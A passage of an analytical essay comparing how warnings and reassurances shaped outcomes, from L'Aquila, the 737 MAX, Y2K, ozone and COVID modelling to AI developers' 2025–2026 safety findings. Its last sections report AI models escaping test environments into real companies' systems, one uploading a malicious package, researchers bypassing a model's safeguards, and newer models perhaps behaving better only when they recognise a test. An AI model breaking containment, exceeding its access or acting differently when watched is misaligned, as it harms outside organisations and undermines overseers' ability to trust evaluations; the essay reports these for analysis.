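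Comparing the same household before and after the message is a better test than comparing cautious families with careless ones. But the two tremors on the last night were of about magnitude 3.0 and 3.7, and the stronger released only a quarter as much energy as the 30 March tremor, so people may have stayed in because they were less frightened. The witnesses were also bereaved and spoke after De Bernardinis's words had become notorious. Prosecutors had little reason to look for families who heard him and went outside anyway, or who stayed in without having heard him. Even if the judge was right about all 29, they were fewer than a tenth of the dead.

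In 2012 the court convicted all seven defendants (six scientists and De Bernardinis) and sentenced each to six years. An appeal court cleared the scientists in 2014 but upheld De Bernardinis's conviction and cut his sentence to two years. Italy's highest court later confirmed this outcome, which Science Chronicle (2016) discussed.

The courts were deciding who was at fault, so the acquittals do not show that the reassurance was harmless. The man who had spoken to the public stayed convicted, but his conviction does not measure how many people he influenced. L'Aquila is still the most complete of the four cases, because the testimony covers each step from a public claim to a belief, a dropped precaution and a death. The reassurance could affect how many people were indoors when the earthquake came, but not the earthquake itself.

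### The Boeing 737 MAX

Reassurance was part of the US process for certifying the Boeing 737 MAX. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new aircraft, but it lets some of the manufacturer's employees do part of the assessment on its behalf. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) draws on the congressional investigation to describe what followed.

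Under pressure from a new Airbus model, Boeing fitted larger engines to its existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added MCAS, software that could push the nose down. MCAS was at first a minor system for rare situations. Boeing later gave it more authority over the aircraft and made it depend on a single sensor, and judged each change acceptable. Faulty sensor data triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

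Boeing claimed that the 737 MAX was a variant of an aircraft already known to be safe. The FAA and airlines relied on this claim, which let airlines avoid expensive simulator training for their pilots. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis that the FAA nominally oversaw, and FAA managers overruled agency engineers who raised concerns.

Barkett and colleagues attribute the weak oversight to trust built up over decades of mostly successful collaboration. That is plausible, but the FAA had also delegated work to manufacturers when they built some of the safest aircraft in history. Delegation contributed to the crashes by removing an obstacle when Boeing had a strong commercial reason to call the aircraft familiar.

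### Applying the idea to AI developers

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers are going through the same process. They identify four mechanisms: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, an organisational structure that keeps safety information from people who could act on it, and regulators who lose their independence. Each model that companies release without catastrophe, they argue, makes it harder to demand stricter standards for the next. Developers also write, carry out and enforce most of the evaluations meant to restrain them, much as Boeing's employees assessed Boeing's aircraft.

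The parallel is strongest on self-assessment, which is visible in the developers' published policies. It is weaker on the claim that people urging caution now have to prove their case, as they did at NASA. To support that claim, Barkett and colleagues cite four works, three of which appeared between 2014 and 2018, before any of today's leading AI products existed. They also cite OpenAI's report on an incident in July 2026, when AI agents under evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into another organisation's live systems. The incident shows that containment failed, but this can happen without a company's standards having slipped.

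Barkett and colleagues admit several limits to their argument. The full record of normalization exists only after a disaster, so they cannot offer a "smoking gun". Staff resignations and revised safety policies fit their account, but also that of organisations learning under difficult conditions. People often disagree about whether an AI system's odd behaviour is a fault, whereas engineers can measure the erosion of an O-ring. AI developers are also more aware of these dangers than NASA or Boeing were at a similar stage. The paper also treats companies and governments as much the same, though their incentives differ.

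One proposed test is to look at what prompts developers to change their safety policies. Developers who are learning would revise them when new evidence about safety appears, while those who are normalizing deviance would loosen them in response to competitors' actions. Some cases would still be hard to classify, since a rival's release can itself be evidence about safety.

### Cases that did not end in disaster

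Investigators found reassurance before all four accidents, but it may be just as common in projects that had none. If nine in ten complex projects have a reassuring assessment on file, whether or not they are safe, then nine in ten accidents will follow one even if the assessments have no effect. To learn whether reassurance adds to the danger, researchers would need to know how often organisations relied on it in the same way without having an accident.

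Feynman found that NASA had also relaxed its standards for the shuttle's main engines. NASA originally certified the engines for half the time that two sample engines had run without failing. When cracks appeared in the turbine blades, it set the limit at 1,375 seconds, the running time at which it had found a crack. It then counted only broken blades as failures, not cracked ones, so by definition no engine had failed. Feynman thought this closely resembled the decline in standards for the boosters. NASA had come to accept both faults, but on *Challenger*'s last flight all three main engines worked perfectly and the booster fault destroyed the shuttle.

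Some organisations have used assurance without apparent complacency. The US Navy lost the submarine *Thresher* and all 129 people aboard in April 1963, and set up its SUBSAFE certification programme that year. The programme covers only the parts that keep water out and allow a flooding submarine to surface. Builders must supply verifiable evidence for each critical part, such as a test result or measurement, and people outside the construction project audit that evidence. Staff study the loss of *Thresher* in regular training, partly to guard against complacency.

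The Navy lost three submarines, counting *Thresher*, in the 18 years before SUBSAFE, and has lost none certified by the programme in the six decades since. *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968, had not been certified. So large a change is unlikely to be luck, but SUBSAFE may not explain all of it. One of the three earlier submarines sank after a battery explosion and another after a collision, which are not the dangers SUBSAFE was mainly designed for, and submarines and their crews' training also improved in other ways. The record does show that an organisation can keep its checks in place through a long run of success.

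The evidence from offshore oil is weaker. The Piper Alpha platform exploded in the North Sea on 6 July 1988, and 167 people died. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, recommended that operators submit a safety case for each installation, and Britain made this a legal requirement in 1992. No British platform has had a comparable disaster since, but Piper Alpha was the only disaster of its size in the roughly 25 years of British offshore drilling up to then. If such disasters happened once every 25 years on average, there would still be about a 30 percent chance of going 30 years without one. Britain also changed other rules after Piper Alpha, including a requirement for emergency valves on pipelines, so even a real improvement might have little to do with the safety cases.

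### The dispute over safety cases

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT who admires SUBSAFE, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. She argued that engineers asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and that they should try to show that it is unsafe instead. She also objected that there was little evidence that safety cases work.

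The Nimrod inquiry seems to support her view, since the people who wrote that safety case believed their conclusion before they began. Defenders of safety cases accept that the bias exists but blame it on how people produce the cases. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) warns that engineers who leave the safety case until after the design come under more pressure to "show the system is safe", and that a safety case written merely to satisfy a requirement will end up as "shelf-ware". Zotov, who wants aviation to adopt safety cases, similarly insists in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* (2021) that a company must own and update its safety case instead of buying one from consultants.

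Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces to keep safety cases but call them "Risk Cases", write them in-house, and make them short and easy to understand. He returned to this proposal in a speech to the nuclear industry, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017). British regulators also kept safety cases. The Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC*, a manual for people who write safety cases for military aircraft, has a chapter on common pitfalls that uses the Nimrod as an example, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation lists the Nimrod's failings in its guidance to inspectors.

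Renaming safety cases might change little if the same people still need the same answer to keep flying. But abolishing them would not remove the bias. Of the four accidents here, only the Nimrod's involved a safety case in the British sense. NASA's managers reassured themselves through flight reviews, and Boeing did so through ordinary certification. A safety case can also follow Leveson's advice to search for ways a system could fail, if its writers have to report what they looked for and what they could not rule out.

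Leveson's complaint about evidence is harder to answer, and some specialists in safety cases share it. *Safety Cases*, a paper whose subtitle refers to an impending crisis, examines what needs safety cases are supposed to meet, how they meet them, and which research methods could show whether they do. Comparing accident rates before and after a new law is a poor test, because governments tend to impose safety cases on a whole industry at once, just after a disaster has made everyone in it more careful.

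## Historical warnings followed by action

When people heed a warning and no disaster follows, investigators have no event to examine, so a warning that worked looks the same as one that was wrong. To count a failed forecast as a case of Schubert's sleepwalk bias, for example, one must show that it failed because of how people reacted.

### Telling a false alarm from a warning that worked

Suppose an observer thinks a warning is equally likely to be sound or baseless. If it is sound, the precautions people take have a 90 percent chance of preventing the disaster. If it is baseless, there will be no disaster whatever they do. When nothing happens, the observer should lower her estimate that the warning was sound only from 50 to 47 percent. Now suppose a neighbouring country took no precautions and also escaped. If the warning was sound, that country had only a 10 percent chance of escaping,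 so her estimate should drop to 8 percent.

Places that did not act on a warning are very informative about whether precautions worked, provided they faced the same danger and did not benefit from other people's precautions. Where no such place exists, researchers can model a world without the action and check parts of the model against measurements. They can also count the faults that people found and repaired in time, and check whether the danger receded before the precautions began, in which case the precautions cannot explain the decline.

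Even when the danger was real and the precautions worked, the warning may have done little to prompt them. People may have reacted to damage they could already see, or they may have been about to act anyway.

### Y2K

Early programmers stored years as two digits to save memory, which meant that many computers would have read 2000 as 1900. Warnings about this fault, known as Y2K or the millennium bug, multiplied during the 1990s. Americans spent about $100 billion on it, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), and worldwide estimates range from $200 billion to $500 billion. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

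The Y2K bug was real. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) lists faults that engineers found beforehand. A Swedish utility tested a reactor's computers by setting them forward to 1 January 2000, and the computers shut the reactor down. Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missile would have failed to fire. Other faults went unnoticed. In January 2000, a program used in nine British hospitals began to miscalculate women's ages, and more than 150 pregnant women got wrong Down's syndrome screening results.

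It is much less clear how many of the repaired faults would have been serious. The most frightening predictions concerned embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pumps and power stations. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts expected 2 to 3 percent of them to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, they had cut the prediction to 0.001 percent on the basis of test results. With roughly 7 billion embedded systems then in the world, this reduced the expected number of failures from at least 140 million to about 70,000. The prediction fell because the early estimates had been far too high, not because of repairs.

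Countries that prepared little offer a further test. According to Quiggin (2004), in *The Y2K scare*, Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and Eastern Europe almost entirely ignored the problem. That September the Senate committee expressed particular concern about breakdowns in China, Russia and Italy, as the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds* reported. None of them suffered a serious one. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a body set up under the United Nations, compared countries' spending in 1999 using telephone lines as a rough measure of how many digital systems each had:

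| Country | Y2K spending per telephone line, 1999 | Serious national disruption |
|---|---:|---|
| Sweden | $318 | None |
| United States | $195 | None |
| Italy | $97 | None |
| Venezuela | $38 | None |
| Bulgaria | $2 | None |

The Center used these figures to argue that the gap between countries was smaller than critics thought. Italy had spent half as much per line of code as the United States. It had also paid less for the same work, because automated tools had cut the cost of repairing a line from a dollar or two in 1996 to a few cents.

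But the index leaves out everything spent before 1999. International Data Corporation, which supplied the figures, put total American spending at $134 billion, or nearly $780 per telephone line. If Italians spent little before 1999, Americans outspent them about eight to one.

Quiggin, an economist who had doubted the Y2K threat in print since 1998, concludes that most of the money was wasted and that "fix on failure", or leaving a system alone until it breaks, would have been enough for all but a few critical systems. The consultancy Gartner had expected 35 percent of Y2K failures to occur during 1999, as computers began handling dates in 2000. No critical system was reported to have failed in 1999, so Quiggin argues that the best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was also zero. This argument is weak for organisations that had repaired their critical systems first, as most sensible ones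 did, but stronger for those that had done little and still had little trouble in 1999.

The experience of small businesses supports his view. Many of America's 23 million small businesses had not prepared, and few reported trouble. In surveys before the new year, over 70 percent of companies said they had already had Y2K glitches, and the public had noticed almost none of them. So the bug was common and usually easy to fix.

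The best reply to Quiggin is that late starters were free-riding. Thomas, who led the consulting firm Deloitte's international Y2K work, argues that they relied on products that suppliers had already corrected and on tools that others had paid to develop. Quiggin asks why Australia did not then copy Italy. One country could do that, but if every country had waited, there would have been no corrected products. Free-riding also makes the lack of serious problems in Italy weaker evidence against the warning, which may have protected Italians by prompting repairs in America.

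Many organisations had also switched to manual operation or put extra staff on standby for the night of the Y2K rollover. Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* notes that British technicians had a long bank holiday in which to fix remaining problems.

The Y2K warnings plainly caused the repairs, since there was no other reason to make them by that date, and the repairs prevented many failures, some of them dangerous. The claim that they averted a global catastrophe has much weaker support, and hardly anyone tried to find out whether it was true. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion, but its government's 17-page published account contained no attempt to weigh costs against benefits.

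### Ozone and the Montreal Protocol

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise damage living things. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy it. *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants* recounts that in 1973 James Lovelock and colleagues found that, for two common CFCs, nearly all that had ever been made was still in the atmosphere, and wrote that the compounds posed "no conceivable hazard". A year later the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would break up in the stratosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone.

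The United States banned CFCs as aerosol propellants in 1978. In 1982 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that production at 1977 levels would eventually remove 5 to 7 percent of the world's ozone. Public attention then faded, and manufacturers went on using CFCs as refrigerants. In 1985 scientists reported a large, unexpected springtime hole in the ozone over Antarctica. The danger had turned out "far worse than forecast", as Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara (2020) put it in *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy*. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out CFCs, in 1987.

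All countries share one atmosphere, so none can serve as a comparison, and researchers instead simulate the "world avoided". *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) simulates a world in which production of ozone-depleting chemicals grows by 3 percent a year. In that world, 17 percent of the ozone present in 1980 is gone by 2020, and 67 percent is gone by 2065. According to NASA, the ultraviolet index on a clear summer day in a mid-latitude city would reach 15 by 2040 and eventually 30, where 10 counts as extreme today.

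Measurements support the chemistry behind these models. *Success of Montreal Protocol Demonstrated by Comparing High-Quality UV Measurements* checked two such simulations against long-term ground records of ultraviolet light. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to their level before the hole appeared. The organization expects ozone to return to 1980 values by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

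The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor test of the warning, because Antarctic weather varies a good deal from year to year while ozone-depleting chemicals decline slowly. WMO (2026) reported that the greatest ozone shortfall in 2025 was more than 25 percent smaller than the 1990–2010 average. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), though the long-term recovery remained on track.

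The 67 percent figure also needs care because it is based on production growing 3 percent a year, reaching ten times its 1987 level by 2065, even as people sunburn faster and faster. That assumption is fine for Newman and colleagues' purpose, which was to find out what unlimited growth would do. But the figure doesn't show what would have happened without Molina and Rowland's warning, because people would surely have reacted to the damage at some point.

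A more realistic alternative is that nobody had suspected CFCs when the ozone hole appeared. Scientists would have had to work out the cause from scratch, with more CFCs already in the air and more being made. The warning itself provided this head start. *The importance of the Montreal Protocol in protecting climate* (2007) comes closest to estimating its effect, using scenarios in which nobody recognised the link in 1974. It concludes that these chemicals, which are also greenhouse gases, would most likely have warmed the climate much more than they did. IGSD's *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path to Recovery* (2025) also charts the effect of the 1974 warning and the boycott its authors called for, alongside that of the treaty.

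### Imperial College's COVID-19 report

On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London published projections of deaths from COVID-19 under several responses:

| Response | Deaths in Great Britain | Deaths in the United States |
|---|---:|---:|
| No rules and no change in anyone's behaviour | 510,000 | 2.2 million |
| Mitigation: isolating cases, quarantining households, distancing for over-70s | about 250,000 | 1.1–1.2 million |
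| Suppression: the strictest measures, switched on and off for two years | about 6,000–50,000 | – |

The top row was a warning in Schubert's sense, and the report called its assumption unlikely, but many readers took the row for a prediction. When Ferguson told a parliamentary committee nine days later that British deaths would probably stay below 20,000, some commentators accused him of abandoning his forecast. He was now using the bottom row, because the government had since imposed a lockdown.

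More than 160,000 people in the United Kingdom died of COVID-19 within two years, a toll that matched none of the modelled scenarios. It was far higher than the model projected under suppression, which the government did not keep up as the model required. It was lower than projected under mitigation, partly because vaccines arrived in December 2020, sooner than most people had expected.

The model's assumption that 0.9 percent of infected people would die was about right. Later antibody surveys in England produced the same figure for the first wave. At that rate, hundreds of thousands of people would die if most of the population were infected.

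It was unrealistic to assume that people would carry on as normal while this happened. In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2021) used mobile-phone records to compare American businesses in the same local area but under different rules. Visits fell by about 60 percentage points, and legal restrictions accounted for only 7 of those points. People had begun staying away before the orders came, and stayed away more where more deaths had been reported.

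Sweden, which never imposed a general lockdown, also had far fewer deaths than forecast. Researchers who adapted Imperial's approach to Sweden projected about 96,000 deaths under its existing policy, but by July 2020 about 5,500 people had died. Swedes had cut their contacts voluntarily, and the government had limited gatherings and moved older students to remote teaching. But Sweden's death rate was then about ten times that of Norway, which had locked down early, so voluntary caution worked much less well than prompt action.

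The evidence for Britain is disputed. The statistician Simon Wood, working backwards from daily deaths, found that fatal infections were probably falling before the lockdown of 23 March. Researchers at Imperial College London found that the epidemic shrank only with the lockdown. Even if Wood is right, the decline was not all voluntary, since the government had advised people to avoid contact from 16 March and closed pubs and schools on the 20th.

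Imperial's report may have sped up decisions by the British and US governments, which both tightened their advice on the day it was published. Italy, Spain and France were already locking down by then, and many people were responding to news from Italian hospitals. Britain's official COVID-19 inquiry cited modelling in 2025 which suggested that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave. If the report brought the lockdown forward by even two or three days, it saved thousands of lives. Nobody can say with confidence that it brought the lockdown forward, because government advisers had seen similar figures before publication and were already changing their minds.

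### Swine flu in 1976

In early 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a swine influenza that resembled the virus of the 1918 pandemic. Tests suggested that it had infected about 230 others on the base. In March President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. No pandemic followed, but over 40 million people were vaccinated between October and mid-December, when officials halted the campaign because the vaccine appeared to cause Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis. The added risk was about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated.

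In this case, the vaccination campaign cannot have prevented a pandemic. The virus had not spread beyond Fort Dix in the seven months before anyone received the vaccine, and it did not appear in the many countries that vaccinated nobody.

The warning may still have been reasonable. *The Swine Flu Affair*, Neustadt and Fineberg's 1978 history of the decision, reports that experts privately put the chance of a pandemic at about 2 to 20 percent. An event with a 10 percent chance usually doesn't happen. Even a 2 percent chance of a pandemic like that of 1957, which killed at least 70,000 Americans, amounts to an expected loss of 1,400 lives, compared with perhaps a few dozen deaths from the vaccine's side effects. Those figures justify making the vaccine, but not injecting it before the virus had spread anywhere. Some advisers, including the polio researcher Albert Sabin, came to favour stockpiling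 it instead. By October, months with no sign of the virus spreading had made a pandemic much less likely, but the plan set no point at which officials would reconsider it.

### Ehrlich's famines

The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by forecasting that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". Famines that decade killed a few million. His defenders sometimes say that the alarm spurred the action that proved him wrong. If so, he was wrong about the effect of action as well as the number of deaths.

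The most important action also came too early to be a response to Ehrlich. Norman Borlaug had been breeding high-yield wheat in Mexico since the 1940s. India imported 18,000 tonnes of the seed in 1966, and its wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. Earlier fears of hunger helped to motivate and fund this work, so food alarms in general arguably deserve some of the credit, though Ehrlich's book deserves very little.

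Slower population growth cannot explain why the predicted famines did not happen either. If the world's population had kept growing at its late-1960s rate, it would have been only two or three percent larger in 1980. The alarm about population did have effects, some of them terrible. It encouraged foreign donors to press for population control, and in 1976–77 the Indian government sterilised about 8 million people, many under coercion.

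Evenson and Gollin (2003) estimated a "world avoided" for food, too. Without the new crop varieties, people in developing countries would have had 13 to 14 percent fewer calories by 2000, and tens of millions more children would have been malnourished. This harm is large, but it is well short of the hundreds of millions of deaths Ehrlich forecast, and it comes two decades after his date. His forecast would probably have failed even without the action.

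### The missile gap

Acting on a warning can also make a danger worse. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American intelligence analysts forecast that the country could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing this "missile gap". Satellite photographs then showed that the United States was ahead. In September 1961 analysts estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers, which was still too high.

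In March 1961, weeks after his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had told reporters that there was no missile gap, Kennedy still asked Congress to speed up the Polaris missile submarines and double production capacity for Minuteman missiles. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen. The Soviet Union placed shorter-range missiles in Cuba in 1962, partly to make up for its inferiority, and then built long-range ones in large numbers, passing 500 in about 1967. The forecast came true about five years late, and the American reaction to it may have been one reason the Soviet Union built so many.

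In a 1967 speech, McNamara said that with better information about Soviet plans the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal, and he described each side's build-up as a reaction to the other's. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter disputed that account, showing that from 1962 American officials had mostly underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy, which is hard to reconcile with exaggerated fears driving the race. Soviet leaders also had other reasons to want parity, including their humiliation over Cuba. The alarm's effect on American spending is well documented, but the claim that this spending led the Soviet Union to build more missiles is plausible and contested.

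### Which warnings changed the outcome

The table ranks the six cases by the strength of the evidence that the warning itself changed the outcome it described.

| Rank | Warning | Evidence that it changed the outcome |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Ozone | Strong: the theory came first, the chemistry is measured, and emissions fell. The size of the head start is uncertain |
| 2 | Y2K | Strong for many ordinary faults, weak for a catastrophe |
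| 3 | Imperial College report | Moderate: the danger was real and days mattered, but people and governments were already reacting |
| 4 | Missile gap | Moderate: it raised American spending, and perhaps the Soviet threat |
| 5 | Ehrlich's famines | Weak: the main remedy came before the book |
| 6 | Swine flu | None for the pandemic, which had failed to spread before vaccination began |

For both ozone depletion and Y2K, specialists could name the faulty component, say how to replace it, and check afterwards that it had been replaced. Ehrlich, by contrast, offered no remedy that he expected to work in time, and the missile gap called for a remedy that an adversary could see and respond to.

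The ranking does not measure how wise the warnings were. Given what people knew in March 1976, vaccine production was easier to defend than some of the Y2K spending in late 1999.

### Trust in later warnings

People remember quiet outcomes as false alarms. In a 2000 survey of 1,750 computing professionals and consumers, which Quiggin cites, 63 percent thought Y2K had been mostly hype. When he sampled 160 news stories that mentioned it in October 2003, more than 100 treated it either as a baseless scare or as the cause of a short-lived boom in equipment sales. Thomas complains that people now use Y2K as a reason to ignore experts on climate change. In *Y2K*, which looks back after 25 years, Quiggin finds that hardly anyone who took part in the argument has changed their mind and that the public is confused.

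This evidence does not show that Y2K led anyone to take fewer precautions against a later danger. Someone who wants to dismiss a climate forecast would find another example if Y2K were not available. Similarly, commentators often blame the 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign for Americans' distrust of vaccines, usually without comparing what people thought or did before and after it.

France provides a better test. Its government ordered 94 million doses of vaccine against the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which turned out milder than feared, and fewer than one in ten people took the vaccine. The following winter, seasonal flu vaccination among people at high risk fell from about 60 percent to 52 percent. This was a change in behaviour rather than opinion, and it came soon after the warning. But the public had also heard a year of argument about the new vaccine's safety and cost, so the fall may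 reflect doubts about vaccines more than doubts about warnings.

Forecasters can also overcorrect. The low American estimates of Soviet missiles in the 1960s followed the embarrassment of the missile gap, and analysts may have been reluctant to sound alarmed again, though Wohlstetter's figures cannot prove this. Together with the conflicting studies of tornado false alarms, these cases suggest that a warning that seems to have failed can make later warnings less effective. No one has measured whether this effect is larger when the earlier warning had in fact worked.

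## What AI developers and governments did after safety findings

AI developers now publish safety findings every few weeks, so readers can check what developers and governments did next. The table lists the main findings from May 2025 to December 2026.

| Date | Finding | What followed | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help novices make biological weapons | Anthropic added filters and tightened security | Its own policy required this in case of doubt |
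| February 2026 | AI help made no significant difference to novices' laboratory work | Anthropic's next top model for general use blocked more biology questions, not fewer | That model was more capable than those in the trial |
| June 2026 | Amazon researchers got Claude Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities | The US government restricted two models, and Anthropic withdrew them and added a filter | The administration's quarrel with Anthropic |
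| 28 July 2026 | An AI model found an attack on the HAWK signature scheme | HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day | None likely |
| July–September 2026 | Models broke into outside systems during tests | Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk and tested for similar behaviour | Other evidence about the models |
| 9 November 2026 | Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be below its higher biology threshold | Anthropic kept its biology filters for general users | Too little time for anyone to relax |
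| 5 December 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in cryptography now in use | Both brought forward their move to newer standards | They were already planning to move |

Most of these entries concern Anthropic, which may not be typical, and developers wrote many of the documents about themselves.

### Claude Opus 4

In 2025, Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required a set of protections called ASL-3 for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it applied those protections even though it had not decided whether the model could give that much help. In one of its trials, participants planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high with the model's help as without it. Anthropic thought this result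 was too close to the danger level to dismiss.

The protections included filters that block dangerous answers about such weapons and tighter controls against theft of the model. The finding mattered largely because Anthropic had decided beforehand what it would do if it was unsure. But eight days before the release, Anthropic had slightly weakened its ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required stopping some sophisticated insiders.

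### The order of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has filters that make it safer for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer filters and went only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter imposing export controls on both. Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

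The reason for the order is partly disputed. The government did not publish the letter, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued the same day, that the letter "did not provide specific details of its national security concern".

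According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order came after officials learned of a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

Testifying to Congress, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary responsible for export controls, would neither confirm nor deny a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House (S&P Global, 2026). He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

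The two accounts are compatible, since Amazon's report could have alerted officials who then made their own assessment. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raises a third explanation, that the model had not seriously frightened the administration, which was punishing Anthropic after almost a year of feuding over military uses of Claude. The feud may explain why officials chose such a blunt measure, but not why the administration also asked OpenAI later that month to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as DW reported. The best-supported explanation is that Amazon's report prompted the order, though the reasons for its severity remain unclear.

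The danger Amazon's researchers found may have been small. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, many less capable ones identified the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit. Anthropic was defending its product, although it says that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre also judged the safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests.

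The government let some US organisations resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. According to Bove (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests.

The alarm changed precautions within days but may not have reduced the danger. If attackers could already get the same help from weaker models, blocking it in Fable 5 would hardly hinder them. The shutdown also cut off people who were using Mythos 5 to defend systems.

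The order may have a more lasting effect on what developers do before a release. Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models, as well as staff and computing power. An executive order of 2 June had already called for a voluntary framework of this kind, so the promise was not purely a reaction to the shutdown. But Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau can limit the spread of their models if they don't follow the framework. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. RANE (2026) reported that OpenAI accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 but said such a process should not become the long-term default.

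### Broken cryptography

HAWK, a digital signature method designed to resist quantum computers, was a candidate to become a US standard after surviving two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com.

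Cryptographers could check the attack on HAWK, the designers were free to act, and nobody yet depended on the scheme, so withdrawing it was easy. The attack almost certainly caused the withdrawal. It is less clear that finding the attack made anyone safer, because HAWK might never have become a standard, or later reviewers might have found the same flaw.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics behind the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, named no algorithms, withheld their methods and said there was no immediate threat to the public. Both companies moved up their own switch to newer, quantum-resistant standards to the first half of 2027. They also restricted access to the findings and said they were adding safeguards against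 their models helping to develop new attacks. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up the same switch.

Many organisations had been planning this switch for years because of quantum computers, so only the earlier date can be a response to the new findings. It is too soon to know whether the warning will change the outcome. If enough organisations switch in time, nobody may ever exploit the weaknesses, and people may remember the warning as a false alarm, as many remember Y2K. But once the companies publish their methods, historians will have an advantage over those who study Y2K, because anyone can try the methods on the old algorithms and see whether the danger was real.

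### Models that broke out of their tests

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One of them uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

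In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (AI pursuing aims its developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". The incidents were probably one reason, although the risk report with the new estimate covers only the period up to 15 July, before Anthropic had disclosed any of them (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*).

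Anthropic's tests also changed, or at least came to cover this behaviour. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that the system card for Mythos 5.2, which sets out the model's test results, includes a test of whether the model tends to publish harmful material to public software registries. The tested behaviour closely matches one of the incidents.

Releases did not visibly slow down. Fable 5.1 followed Fable 5 after 84 days, and Fable 5.2 followed after another 69, with Claude Opus 5.5 released in between. Release timing is only a crude measure of caution, since fixing a misconfigured test need not delay a release.

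A separate incident, in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, provides some evidence on outcomes. When the institute replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often. Their output also more often included statements that they were being tested, so they may be safer or merely better at recognising a test.

### Whether reassuring results led anyone to relax

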